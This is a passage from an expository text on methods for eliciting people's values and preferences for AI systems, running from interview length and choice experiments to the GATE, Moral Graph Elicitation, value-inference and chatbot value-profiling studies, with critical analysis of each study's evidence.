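| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model clearly beat the weighted sum only for respondents who had been programmed to use rules of this kind. For real people, the two were practically equal. This doesn't show that real people use weighted sums, because counting correct predictions can fail to distinguish the two models. Suppose the woman who wanted an alert after three missed doses approves of a report 12 per cent of the time after one or two missed doses, and 88 per cent after three or more. A weighted sum might put her approval at 38 per cent after two and 62 per cent after three. It replaces her threshold with a gradual rise, but it still predicts "no" after two and "yes" after three, as the correct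 model does.

The two-stage model may be more useful as a description. In the model fitted to one real participant's choices, a first dependent mattered much more than a second, and extra years of life counted only for patients without dependents. The weighted sum could not represent either pattern, but it predicted this person's choices almost as well (76 per cent against 78), so the evidence that the participant actually thought this way is suggestive at best.

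Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand these models or recognize their own values in them. A designer could first show the patient the rule fitted to her answers in plain words, such as "tell my doctor after three missed doses, or after one if it is insulin", and ask whether she agrees. She could correct a threshold more easily than a numerical weight, such as 1.3 on safety. If she rejects a rule that predicts her answers well, the designer should ask her why before programming the rule.

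## Depth against interview length

An elderly patient might want her home assistant to tell her doctor when she misses an insulin dose, except while her daughter is staying or when she has skipped the dose on purpose because her blood sugar is low. The *depth* of an interview is how much it reveals about her values, including exceptions like these, her reasons, and interactions between factors. *Interview length* is the time and effort it requires from her. A longer interview can reveal more, but she may tire or give up before it does.

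### What a dozen choices can reveal

Suppose a designer describes missed doses with nine factors, each with two levels. This gives 2⁹ = 512 situations and 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 possible pairs. At ten seconds a pair, the patient would need about 363 hours to compare them all.

A choice model needs far fewer answers because it only has to estimate weights. A weighted sum of nine factors has nine weights. If any two factors can also interact, there are 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 more, for a total of 45. Interactions among three factors would add another 84.

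A dozen forced choices have 4,096 possible sets of answers, but nine factors can be ranked in 362,880 orders. The patient would have to answer at least 19 questions before a program could tell every order apart, even if she made no mistakes and every question were ideal. Real answers carry less information. If people repeat their choices about 80 per cent of the time, in line with the figures that Chen and Liu cite, and are equally likely to make a mistake on every question, about 11 per cent of their answers are mistakes. Each answer then carries at most half a bit, and ranking the nine factors takes at least 38 answers. Learning how much more one factor matters than another takes even longer.

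The designer can learn much more from the same dozen choices when many people answer them. If the program draws levels at random, a given factor differs between the two options in about half the pairs. To find out whether insulin matters more for patients who live alone, the designer needs pairs in which the medicine differs and the household doesn't, and only about a quarter of the pairs meet both conditions.

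| | One person, 12 choices | 1,000 people, 12 choices each |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in which a given factor differs | About 6 | About 6,000 |
| Margin of error for how often people favour one level | ±40 points | ±1.3 points |
| Choices that help to estimate a given interaction | About 3 | About 3,000 |
| Margin of error for the interaction | Too few answers to say | ±3.6 points |

These 95 per cent margins treat all answers as independent. The real margins for the crowd would be somewhat wider, because each person gives several related answers.

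The Moral Machine's averages are therefore precise, but the personal summaries it showed users are imprecise because they relied on only two dedicated dilemmas per character factor. Someone who saved the fitter group both times may care about fitness, but a person choosing by coin toss would do the same in a quarter of sessions.

Adaptive questioning and an "I can't decide" button both get more information from each answer. The designer can also shorten the interview by dropping factors. Four factors have only 24 possible rankings, so at half a bit per answer the minimum falls from 38 answers to ten. The designer can also let the patient reply in words. If she says "tell my doctor, but not while my daughter is here", she reveals an interaction between factors that a program might need dozens of choices to detect.

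### Five minutes with GPT-4

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, write the trade-off as a total that the designer should make as small as possible:

E[α · *C*(*s*) + β · *A*(*f*, *f̂*(*s*))].

Here *s* is the record of an interview and *C* is the time and effort the interview takes. *A* is the disagreement on new cases between the person's own judgements, *f*, and the predictions of a model built from the record, *f̂*(*s*). The designer chooses α and β to reflect how much *C* and *A* matter, and E is the average over people.

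The invented figures below show how the best interview length depends on these weights. Each total is the interview's length in minutes plus the percentage of wrong predictions, with each percentage point converted into minutes.

| Interview length | Wrong predictions | Total if a point is worth 1 minute | Total if it is worth 5 minutes | Total if it is worth 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30% | **35** | 155 | 905 |
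| 20 minutes | 22% | 42 | **130** | 680 |
| 120 minutes | 18% | 138 | 210 | **660** |

The designer of a music recommender might accept the first of these trade-offs and choose the five-minute interview. A longer interview may be worthwhile for an assistant that can report a patient to her doctor, because a mistake there does more harm.

Li and colleagues gave every participant up to five minutes and compared how well different ways of asking questions worked in that time. They did not try to find the best interview length. They were testing *generative active task elicitation* (GATE), in which a language model writes each question after reading the person's earlier answers. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model.

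The experiment had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. GPT-4 invented cases for some groups to judge, and asked other groups either yes-or-no or open questions. For comparison, other groups wrote a prompt describing what they wanted. For the articles, two more groups labelled existing headlines, one set drawn at random and the other selected for variety. Each combination of subject and method had between 19 and 31 participants.

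An invented case about stealing bread might describe someone who takes a loaf from a large corporation to feed a family after failing to find work. One participant accepted this but would have objected if the motive had been revenge. A yes-or-no question concerned someone who could afford the bread but found the shop closed. The participant said no and added that breaking in would damage the shop. People could always type more than the question required, so they sometimes gave a reason even when asked only for a yes or no.

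Participants then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from the transcript, giving each prediction as a probability. If it put the chance of a "yes" at 80 per cent, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. Li and colleagues calculated this score using the transcript up to each minute and compared it with GPT-4's score without any information about the person. They then measured the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when a method elicits useful information early.

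GPT-4's questions improved its predictions in all three subjects. The improvement was statistically significant for articles and for stealing bread, but for email addresses only the invented cases produced a significant gain. The questions beat prompts in 6 of 10 comparisons by the final score and in 7 of 10 by the area under the curve. Yes-or-no questions beat prompts in every subject. For articles, open questions also clearly beat labelling headlines.

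In the moral domain, however, none of the three kinds of question was significantly better than a prompt. This doesn't show that they were equally good, because an experiment with 30 people in each group has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The researchers also invented the test cases, so a method scored well if it uncovered the exceptions they had thought of. Li and colleagues call the moral domain very simplistic.

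Participants generally rated answering questions as no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so, especially when they judged cases or answered yes or no. Those who wrote prompts also overestimated how much they had covered. After they saw the test cases, their average rating of their own coverage fell from 5.4 to 4.8 out of 7 for stealing bread, and from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". A case can reveal an exception that people don't think of when they state a general rule.

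Only part of what people say in five minutes can improve predictions about them individually, because they share many of their judgements with other people. Li and colleagues found that disagreement among participants on the test cases averaged 0.77 bits, about the same as a 77-to-23 split. Participants agreed almost completely on some cases and split evenly on others. A designer who knows which cases divide people can spend the five minutes on those.

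Another possible problem is that the model's questions changed what people thought. The share of "yes" answers to each test case was about the same whether people had talked with GPT-4 or written a prompt. This suggests that the questions didn't cause large shifts in one direction, but shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in these averages.

Models that have overtaken GPT-4 may ask better questions, as Li and colleagues expected of larger models. They also suggested combining free conversation with the calculations of active learning, so that the model would ask about whatever it was least sure of. In their experiment, they gave GPT-4 only a short instruction to write the most informative question it could. Designers also can't safely test such an interviewer on simulated people. When GPT-4 simulated the respondents, the ranking of methods roughly matched the human results for questions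 about articles and email addresses, but not for those about stealing bread.

### From a survey to ten choices

Some users find even five minutes of typing too much. *Choice Vectors* (Watson, Nguyen et al., 2025) describes three versions of a tool that learns how a person wants a language model to behave. The first was a long survey about preferences and background. Few people completed it, and some did not want to give sensitive details without knowing the purpose. In the second, a language model chatted with users and summarized what it learned on a "character card". About 20 per cent left after a few exchanges, and others said even a casual chat took too much sustained attention. Experienced users found it a slow way to state a specific preference.

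In the third version, users see about ten pairs of statements and choose the statement they agree with more in each pair. In a pilot with 20 participants, most finished within three minutes, taking less than ten seconds per choice. Watson and colleagues report that this version cut drop-out by more than half.

More people may finish a three-minute task than a long one, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Watson and colleagues do not say how many people used the survey or the chat, and they did not assign users to the three versions at random. The later users may have been more patient, or the later software may have been better. A sample of 20 is also too small to measure drop-out well. If the true drop-out rate had stayed at 20 per cent, there would still be about a one in five chance that two or fewer people out of 20 would leave.

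A higher completion rate doesn't show that ten choices capture what people value. Watson and colleagues tested whether the model's output suited its users, and between 70 and 85 per cent thought personalized text was closer to the style they had declared. But the program based this personalization on a few sample texts that participants had liked or disliked, rather than on the ten choices. The test also concerned style and tone. The models were GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, which are both much weaker than current ones.

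Most of the pairs are general statements instead of situations. In one, the user chooses between finding sarcastic humour acceptable in almost all contexts and preferring sincere language even when it is critical. Someone who is sarcastic with friends and sincere at work could agree with both. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the tool will miss rules that depend on context unless it asks about them. They also report more consistent answers and higher engagement with concrete scenes, though they give no figures for either. In one such scene, the user chooses between an email that opens with "Hey there!" and a joke, and one that opens formally and sticks to the point.

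A more promising approach is to ask users about their preferences when they already want to give feedback. Many chatbots have a button that makes the model rewrite its answer. Watson and colleagues added choices to this button, such as "more formal" or "more concise", and found that formality and length accounted for about 80 per cent of the requests. Each click adds to the person's profile without a separate interview. This approach works less well for rare and serious events, because the assistant would learn what the patient wants only after making a mistake with her insulin.

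### Tired respondents and crowded screens

People who finish a long survey may still stop thinking about their answers. Survey researchers call this *satisficing*. Respondents take shortcuts that are just good enough to reach the next screen, such as comparing the options on only one feature or always clicking the option on the left.

Repetition alone seems to cause less of this than one might expect. In 2015, 4,921 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each chose between two imaginary presidential candidates 30 times. A candidate's party changed the chance of being chosen by 26 percentage points in the first choice, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. The effect of education fell from 19 points to 15 and then to 14. Most of the decline came between the first choice and the second, which looks more like people learning the task than getting tired. Another online panel of 1,613 people, who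 were less used to surveys, showed much the same pattern.

The number of features on each screen can matter more. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beyond the breaking point?* that showing fewer features to avoid satisficing leads to a different problem, which they call *masking*. Respondents use the features they can see to guess at those they can't. If a tool for the home assistant shows that a patient lives alone but not how frail she is, people may assume she is frail. The measured effect of living alone then includes some of the effect of frailty. Adding frailty as a feature solves this but gives people more to read.

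To measure satisficing separately from masking, Bansak and colleagues needed extra features from which people could infer nothing about the main ones. They showed people the four main features of a candidate or hotel room, asked them to guess the others, and kept those for which the guesses hardly depended on what people had seen. For example, people can't infer a politician's party from the name of a famous relative. The researchers then showed other respondents 15 pairs of candidates or rooms with the four main features and a varying number of these fillers. For the longest lists of candidate features, they added some fillers without testing them first.

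| Main feature | Effect with no fillers | Effect with many fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Senate candidate shares the respondent's party | 20 points | No lower than 15, with up to 35 fillers |
| Hotel room has an ocean view | 18 points | 8 points, with 18 fillers |
| Hotel room charges for fast internet instead of including a standard connection | −30 points | −13 points, with 18 fillers |

The fillers for candidates were mostly irrelevant, and people could skip them. Those for hotel rooms, such as pillow material, might affect someone's stay, and the effects of the main features fell by more than half. Part of this decline may be sensible, since the view from a room can matter less when a guest has 21 other things to consider. Bansak and colleagues interpret the decline mainly as satisficing. They also found it when people rated the rooms instead of choosing between them, so the choice format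 doesn't explain it.

For the home assistant, every feature on the screen should be relevant, so the hotel results are the better guide. With six extra features, the effect of the ocean view was still 14 points, which suggests that practised online respondents can manage about ten features in all. Frail patients may manage fewer, and choices about illness may tire people sooner than choices about hotels.

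A stable average also doesn't mean that every respondent stayed attentive. If one person in ten starts clicking at random halfway through, the average effects in the second half shrink by about a tenth, which hardly matters for estimates about a population. But that person's answers from the second half are useless for a personal profile, and the designer may not notice.

### What two hours of conversation add

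Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested the opposite extreme by having an AI program interview 1,052 adults in the United States by voice for about two hours each. The program followed the script of the American Voices Project, which asks people for their life story and their views on society, and added its own follow-up questions. The average transcript had 6,491 words.

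Participants also completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They then played five games for real money, some of which involved sharing the money with another player. Two weeks later they repeated the measures. Park and colleagues gave a language model different information about each person and had it predict that person's answers without seeing them. The figures below come from a revised version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic. The last column is the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

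| Information about the person | Survey answers predicted | Correlation for personality | Error in the games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% | 0.80 | Not reported |
| Bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% | 0.82 | Not reported |
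| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The full interview raised accuracy 9 points above that from demographics alone. A random fifth of it, equivalent to 24 minutes of talk, added 6.7 points, or about three-quarters as much. That is 0.28 points per minute, compared with 0.02 for the other 96 minutes. Under the objective of Li and colleagues, the extra time is worthwhile only if mistakes are weighted very heavily.

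However, a 24-minute interview might not do as well as a random fifth of a two-hour one. A random selection from a long conversation touches on most of its subjects, whereas a short interview would have to skip some or rush through them all. People may also say things in the second hour that they would not have told a stranger in the first few minutes. To settle this, researchers would have to interview some people for 24 minutes and others for two hours.

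Once the interview is long enough, different questions help more than more conversation. Adding survey answers to the whole interview raised the model's accuracy by another 3.4 points. Interviews better predicted answers about work, religion and well-being, while survey questions better predicted attitudes. The transcripts contained a direct answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, a person who mentions being a full-time student is unlikely to have a supervisor at work.

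The paragraphs people wrote about their background and character were no more useful than their demographics. Prompts also gave weak results in the experiment by Li and colleagues, though those prompts were about the task. In both cases, people had to decide for themselves what to mention.

Neither interviews nor surveys improved predictions in the games for money, where using everyone's average choice as the prediction gave an error of 0.28. This is a serious limit for a designer, because dividing money with a stranger is closer to a conflict of values than most survey questions are. Park and colleagues suggest that people may describe their values well without revealing how incentives affect what they do. They propose adding a short series of hypothetical choices about dividing money between oneself and someone else, but have not yet tested this. If it worked, a few minutes of hypothetical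 choices would provide information that a two-hour interview did not.

Other people's answers can replace part of the interview. When Park and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions, its accuracy rose from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent. Training it with demographics alone gave only 62.2 per cent. The model still needed a good deal of information about the individual, but it no longer had to infer how attitudes are related from that person alone.

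Even when simulations of people drew on both interviews and surveys, their answers varied less than real ones, with 87 per cent of the standard deviation. In five social science experiments, the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times as large as those among the real participants. A designer who interviewed people once and used such simulations to answer every later question would overestimate how much people agree and how strongly changes to the assistant would affect their answers.

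All these figures come from the same 1,052 people, and the results vary with the language model. An older model, GPT-4o, closed less of the gap between simulated and real averages when it received the interviews and surveys. Repeating the work with new people is expensive. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, or about $63,000 in all. *InterviewSim* (2026) also cites collection cost as the reason interview datasets stay small.

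### Choosing a length for the purpose

Before building the home assistant, a company needs to find out what it has overlooked. Short sessions of choices between random situations are poor at revealing this. With nine two-level factors, an exception that depends on five of them applies to 16 of the 512 situations. A dozen random pairs include 24 situations, which gives a 53 per cent chance of including at least one of the 16. Even then, the designer would probably dismiss a single odd answer as a mistake.

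Open questions and invented cases work better for this search for exceptions, in interviews of perhaps half an hour to an hour. The number of people interviewed matters as well as the length of each interview. If one patient in 20 has a certain exception and always mentions it, 20 interviews have a 64 per cent chance of uncovering it, and 59 have a 95 per cent chance. The designer can stop when several interviews in a row bring up nothing new, then add the exceptions to the tool as new factors or options.

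To estimate what patients want on average, the company should ask many people a few questions each. Suppose 200 people make a dozen choices each, and how often a person favours the safer option varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The margin of error for the average is then about ±3.8 points. Doubling the choices per person reduces it to ±3.3, while doubling the number of people yields the same total number of answers and reduces it to ±2.7. Short sessions also keep more of the people who would abandon a long one, and those people may have different values from the ones who stay.

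An individual patient's profile needs more of her time, but the company can reduce what it has to learn. It can use the population's answers as a starting guess and ask her only about the cases on which people differ. It can also focus on the four or five factors that affect the assistant's options. Twenty to thirty choices, with room to add a condition in words, would be a reasonable first trial, and practised respondents can manage that many. If the model poorly predicts a few answers held back from fitting, asking her why she chose as she did will probably help more than asking for another ten choices.

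She doesn't have to answer everything in one sitting. The assistant could ask ten questions during setup about the cases where a mistake would be dangerous, and leave questions about the wording and timing of reminders until she has used it for a week. It could then ask one or two questions at a time, and stop whenever she says she has had enough.

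## Interfaces that ask for reasons

Suppose Ruth and Sam both say "no" when a tool asks whether a home assistant should inform the doctor about a missed dose. Ruth thinks her medicines are nobody else's business. Sam expects the message to sit unread until Monday and would rather the assistant phoned his daughter at once. A designer who knew this would have the assistant let Ruth mark a dose as skipped and then leave her alone, but would give Sam a faster and more intrusive alarm. Asking "why?" would reveal the different reasons behind their identical answers, though an open question takes longer to answer.

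### From a hard question to a values card

In *Moral Graph Elicitation*, a language model asks people for their reasons, and other participants judge which reasons are wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed the method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* to guide what chatbots such as ChatGPT tell their users. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining a value as a criterion for choosing that is not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend may want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because the friendship matters to her beyond the choice of restaurant.

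A session starts with a contentious question that a user might ask ChatGPT. Participants in the trial picked one of three. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to handle a 10-year-old who spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The participant then types what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

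GPT-4 asks what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices. If the participant answers with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asks what good thing the rule protects. If the participant has no answer, it asks about a time when they lived by this value, or about someone they admire who does. It keeps asking until it can write a *values card*, which has a title, a short instruction, and a list of things to look out for. The participant can ask for changes. In the trial, the process produced a card for 97 per cent of participants.

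The list matters most because people mean different things by the same word. One person who values honesty looks for the limits of the evidence behind a claim, while another looks for how a listener could misunderstand it. For the home assistant, Ruth's card might list "who would find out what I take", and Sam's might list "how soon someone could reach me". A designer could work from either card, but not from two answers of "no" without reasons.

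A program compares each new card with the earlier ones and merges cards that direct attention to the same things. Afterwards, 95 per cent of participants said the merged card represented them well.

### Which value is wiser

A chatbot needs a way to choose between cards when they conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues have participants judge changes from one value to another. Card A is *wiser* than card B in a given context if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there. This may be because A clarifies what mattered about B, or because A balances B with other concerns. Klingefjord and colleagues reject voting and averaging because both lose the context in which a value applies and favour common values over ones that people have come to through experience.

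To make the judgement easier, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who change in this way. In one, the narrator wanted to instil discipline to foster a sense of achievement, then realized that curiosity could do more for achievement than discipline alone. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser, or answered "not sure". If a majority said yes, the program drew an arrow from discipline to curiosity. It drew no arrow between curiosity and a healthy family environment. Someone who moves from one to the other has decided that something else is important, but does not understand the first value any better.

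The cards and arrows make up the *moral graph*. Each arrow carries a context, such as advising someone in distress. Klingefjord and colleagues find the leading card for a context using PageRank, an algorithm first developed to rank web pages. Each card passes most of its score along its arrows, so a card gains more when people judge it wiser than a highly ranked card. Suppose voters judge card C wiser than both A and B, and card D wiser than C. C has two arrows pointing to it and D has one. If each card passes on 85 per cent of its score, a common setting, C gets 34 per cent of the total and D gets 41 per cent. D ranks first because C passes on much of the score it received from A and B. This makes sense only if people who prefer C to A would also prefer D to A, an assumption that Klingefjord and colleagues say needs more research.

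### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median session took 15 minutes, and the finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Most participants (89.1 per cent) felt well represented by the process, about 70 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants.

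To measure fairness, the researchers showed each participant their own card beside two neighbouring cards in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. 89 per cent agreed that their card had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe what seems to be the same figure as the share of people with a "less wise" card who endorsed the winning card ahead of their own. Participants could think their card's position was fair without thinking the winning card was better, so only the second description would show people recognizing a value wiser than their own.

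For comparison, the researchers ran two studies of 300 people each on a platform where participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every legitimacy question they compared. Some of that difference may come from the format. People who spend 15 minutes answering questions about themselves may feel better represented than people who vote on statements, regardless of how the answers are used.

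In one published transcript, a participant began by writing that abortion is murder. GPT-4 asked about a decision of her own, and she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. The interview produced a card, "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage people to follow other religions. GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users, although the graph is meant to guide a model that everyone uses. She finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", but the transcript ends with the card unchanged, so it omits a condition that mattered a great deal to her.

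The method also removed her opening claim, by design. Klingefjord and colleagues treat a slogan such as "abortion is murder" as ideology and look for a personal value behind it. This helps explain how people from across the political spectrum could agree on a graph. They agreed on how a chatbot should talk to someone making a decision, which is useful to its designer, but they did not settle whether abortion is wrong.

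### Can people recognize a wiser value?

The arrows are only as reliable as the judgements behind them, which GPT-4 strongly influenced. It chose which values to link and was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the method open to the model's biases and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. There is good reason to worry, since *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice influenced whether people would sacrifice one life to save five, even when it came without an argument.

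A designer could reverse the stories to test whether readers are responding to the values or to GPT-4's writing. Suppose 70 per cent of readers say that a parent became wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity. If 65 per cent of a second group say the same about a parent who moved from curiosity to discipline, the votes mostly measure how well GPT-4 writes. If only 20 per cent do, readers are probably responding to the values. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

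They do point out that the graph contained only one small cycle, in which people judged B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C. Random votes would probably have produced more cycles, so this is some evidence of coherence. But a cycle can appear only if GPT-4 happens to write stories that connect the values in a loop. Each arrow also received few votes, since 500 people judging three stories each give at most 1,500 judgements, or about 15 for each of the 100 arrows. With 15 votes, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points.

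Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether values from one question would carry over to another. Participants saw a mixture of cards and selected those that would be wise to apply to their own question. They selected cards written for that question 38.2 per cent of the time and cards written for the other questions 38.3 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the values generalize. However, the rates would also match if the cards were so agreeable that people approved of them anywhere. The program had also chosen the cards partly for their similarity to the participant's own.

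The best evidence that the graph favours experience comes from the abortion question. In 60 chats, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The card they most often produced, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as the researchers added arrows from more participants, but slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes. A method that finds expertise should produce this pattern, but the evidence is a single card from 22 per cent of those chats, or about 13 people.

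*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper that places the method in a wider programme, describes the graph as a way to identify a group's wisest values. The votes show only that most readers of a particular story thought its narrator had become wiser. That may still be better guidance for a chatbot than a count of popular opinions.

### Inferring values from choices and written reasons

Klingefjord and colleagues keep the reason and set the verdict aside, but a designer can also keep both and compare them. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides the work of inferring values into three steps. *Identification* finds the values relevant in a particular setting, *estimation* works out how each person ranks them, and *aggregation* combines the rankings of a group. People's priorities depend on the setting. For example, someone who usually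 puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic.

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) tested ways of doing the second step. The data came from a 2020 energy policy survey by the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies and could then write a reason for each choice; 876 of them wrote a total of 3,229 reasons. Four readers identified 18 values in these reasons, and the researchers kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

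To estimate values from the points, the researchers counted a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 of the written reasons for that policy mentioned it. For example, a resident might give 60 points to letting inhabitants organize their own energy and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places. All five values are relevant to the first policy, but only cost and nature are relevant to the second, so cost and nature score 60 + 40 = 100 each and the other three score 60. If she explained only her first choice, writing that residents should decide for themselves, the choice-based ranking would still put cost and nature, which she never mentioned, above the value she gave as her reason.

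When choices and reasons conflict in this way, Liscio and colleagues give priority to the reasons. They rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deliberating. If self-determination influenced her choice, it should therefore appear in her explanation. One of their methods uses written reasons only to break ties. Another uses them to override choices. She mentioned self-determination but not cost or nature, so this method treats those two as having played no part in her first choice and removes their 60 points. A third method applies when someone's reasons for different policies imply opposite rankings. It has no effect here because she explained only one policy.

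The table shows each method applied to this invented resident. The last column shows how often the method agreed with two human judges who had read real participants' choices and reasons.

| Method | Ranking for this resident | Agreement with judges |
|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | Cost and nature tied; then the other three | 27.0% |
| Written reasons alone | Self-determination; then the other four | 68.9% |
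| Reasons break ties | Cost and nature tied; then self-determination; then leadership and cooperation | 44.3% |
| Reasons overrule choices | Self-determination, leadership and cooperation tied; then cost and nature | 59.8% |
| Conflicts between reasons resolved | Same as choices alone | 22.1% |
| Previous three methods combined | Self-determination; then leadership and cooperation tied; then cost and nature | 71.3% |

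The combined method agreed with the judges 2.6 times as often as choices alone did, but almost all of that gain came from the written reasons. The judges agreed with each other on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they made, and the researchers calculated the agreement rates from those 122. The combined method therefore matched the judges on only three more comparisons than written reasons alone did. For the invented resident, the combined method ranks leadership above cost, although she mentioned neither.

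These results don't show that choices generally reveal little about values, because this survey linked cost to all six policies. The choice-based method therefore ranked cost first or tied for first for everyone, however they divided their points. A tool that varied cost separately from the other values would have revealed more with the same number of choices. The judges had also read the written reasons, which gave methods based on those reasons an advantage. Nobody asked the residents whether the rankings were right.

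### When the choice and the reason disagree

A conflict may mean that the person is inconsistent or that the program has misread her. The language model that sorted reasons by value made many mistakes. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, was 0.64 out of 1. The resident may also have expected a policy to have different effects than the designer did. For example, she might support large-scale generation because she thinks it will leave her own village free to decide. The designer's table of policies and values doesn't include that link.

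Liscio and colleagues propose finding the people whose two value rankings, one based on their reasons and one on their points, differ most, and asking them whether the program interpreted their reasons correctly. Their corrected answers would then train the language model, which should improve the estimates for everyone else. In a simulation using labels that human readers had already supplied, choosing people by the size of this difference worked no better than choosing them at random. The procedure tended to pick people who had written very little, because their reasons left most values tied and so gave a ranking very different from the one based on their points. A designer using this method should treat missing reasons as missing data and look for conflicts only where the person has written something.

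The last step, aggregation, requires choosing how to combine people's ratings. Suppose four residents rate the importance of self-determination at 2 out of 10 and a fifth rates it at 6. Minimizing the total distance from everyone's ratings gives a group rating of 2, while minimizing the largest distance from any one person's rating gives 4. The second method protects minorities better but is easier to manipulate. If the fifth resident exaggerates and reports 10, the second method's result rises to 6, while the first's stays at 2. Liscio and colleagues warn about this weakness in their 2023 paper and suggest reporting several group rankings when people fall into distinct camps.

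### A month of conversation with a chatbot

People also mention what matters to them when nobody has asked. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) introduced the *Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit* to study how well a language model can find values in casual conversation and how people react to the result. Twenty people in their twenties, recruited through personal and professional networks, texted for about a month with Day, a chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions told it to chat like a good friend and did not mention values. Participants wrote an average of 159 messages each and completed a standard survey by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures 19 values with three questions each.

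In a two-hour interview, participants first explored a map of topics from their own chats. A language model had extracted 2,207 topics from the group's chats and sorted them into areas such as people, work and leisure. Each topic linked to the messages it came from. Participants gave the map an average of 3.95 out of 5 for representing their values. Several said it showed connections they had not noticed. One pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the model's impression of her would be based on only that part of her life.

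Next, the model answered questions as if it were the participant. Two questions were about wealth and community, and participants had written the other three, such as "what does love mean to you". Participants rated four unlabelled answers from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

| What the model based its answer on | Average rating for participants' own questions |
|---|---|
| The month of chats | 4.83 |
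| The participant's survey scores | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the participant's views | 2.27 |

The ratings reflect both what an answer claims and how it sounds, and answers based on the chats could copy a person's phrasing. Even so, answers based on 19 survey scores were rated nearly as high as those based on a month of messages. Answers based on random values also rated fairly high, which suggests that people readily see themselves in pleasant, general statements.

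Finally, the model predicted each participant's survey answers from the chats and gave a first-person reason for each prediction. It matched the participant's answer exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. This was somewhat better than chance, since random guesses on a six-point scale would match exactly 17 per cent of the time and come within one point of a random answer 44 per cent of the time. When participants compared unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own survey answers.

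The explanations show how the model went wrong. It gave one participant a low score for valuing wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. It inferred that another cared greatly about never being shamed because she had described herself as embarrassed to exist, but she said she didn't really care what other people thought of her. It also treated subjects that participants hadn't mentioned as unimportant to them. One man had given 5 out of 6 to living in a secure and stable country, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. After reading the explanation, he agreed with the model.

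Yun and colleagues see his reaction as *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own judgement. Other participants had better reasons for changing their minds. One had misread some survey questions. Another had rated caring for nature at 5 but accepted the model's rating of 2 as fair, because she did little to protect it. Her case is ambiguous, since a person can value something and still neglect it, so neither rating can be treated as the correct answer.

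By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values, and 17 were concerned about companies building profiles of people's values. Yun and colleagues note that they measured perceived understanding. They recommend that tools show the evidence behind an inference, give reasons for and against it, and ask users for their own view first. Asking first would have helped the man who changed his mind about security, because he would have had his own reason to weigh against the model's.

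### Reasons invented after the verdict

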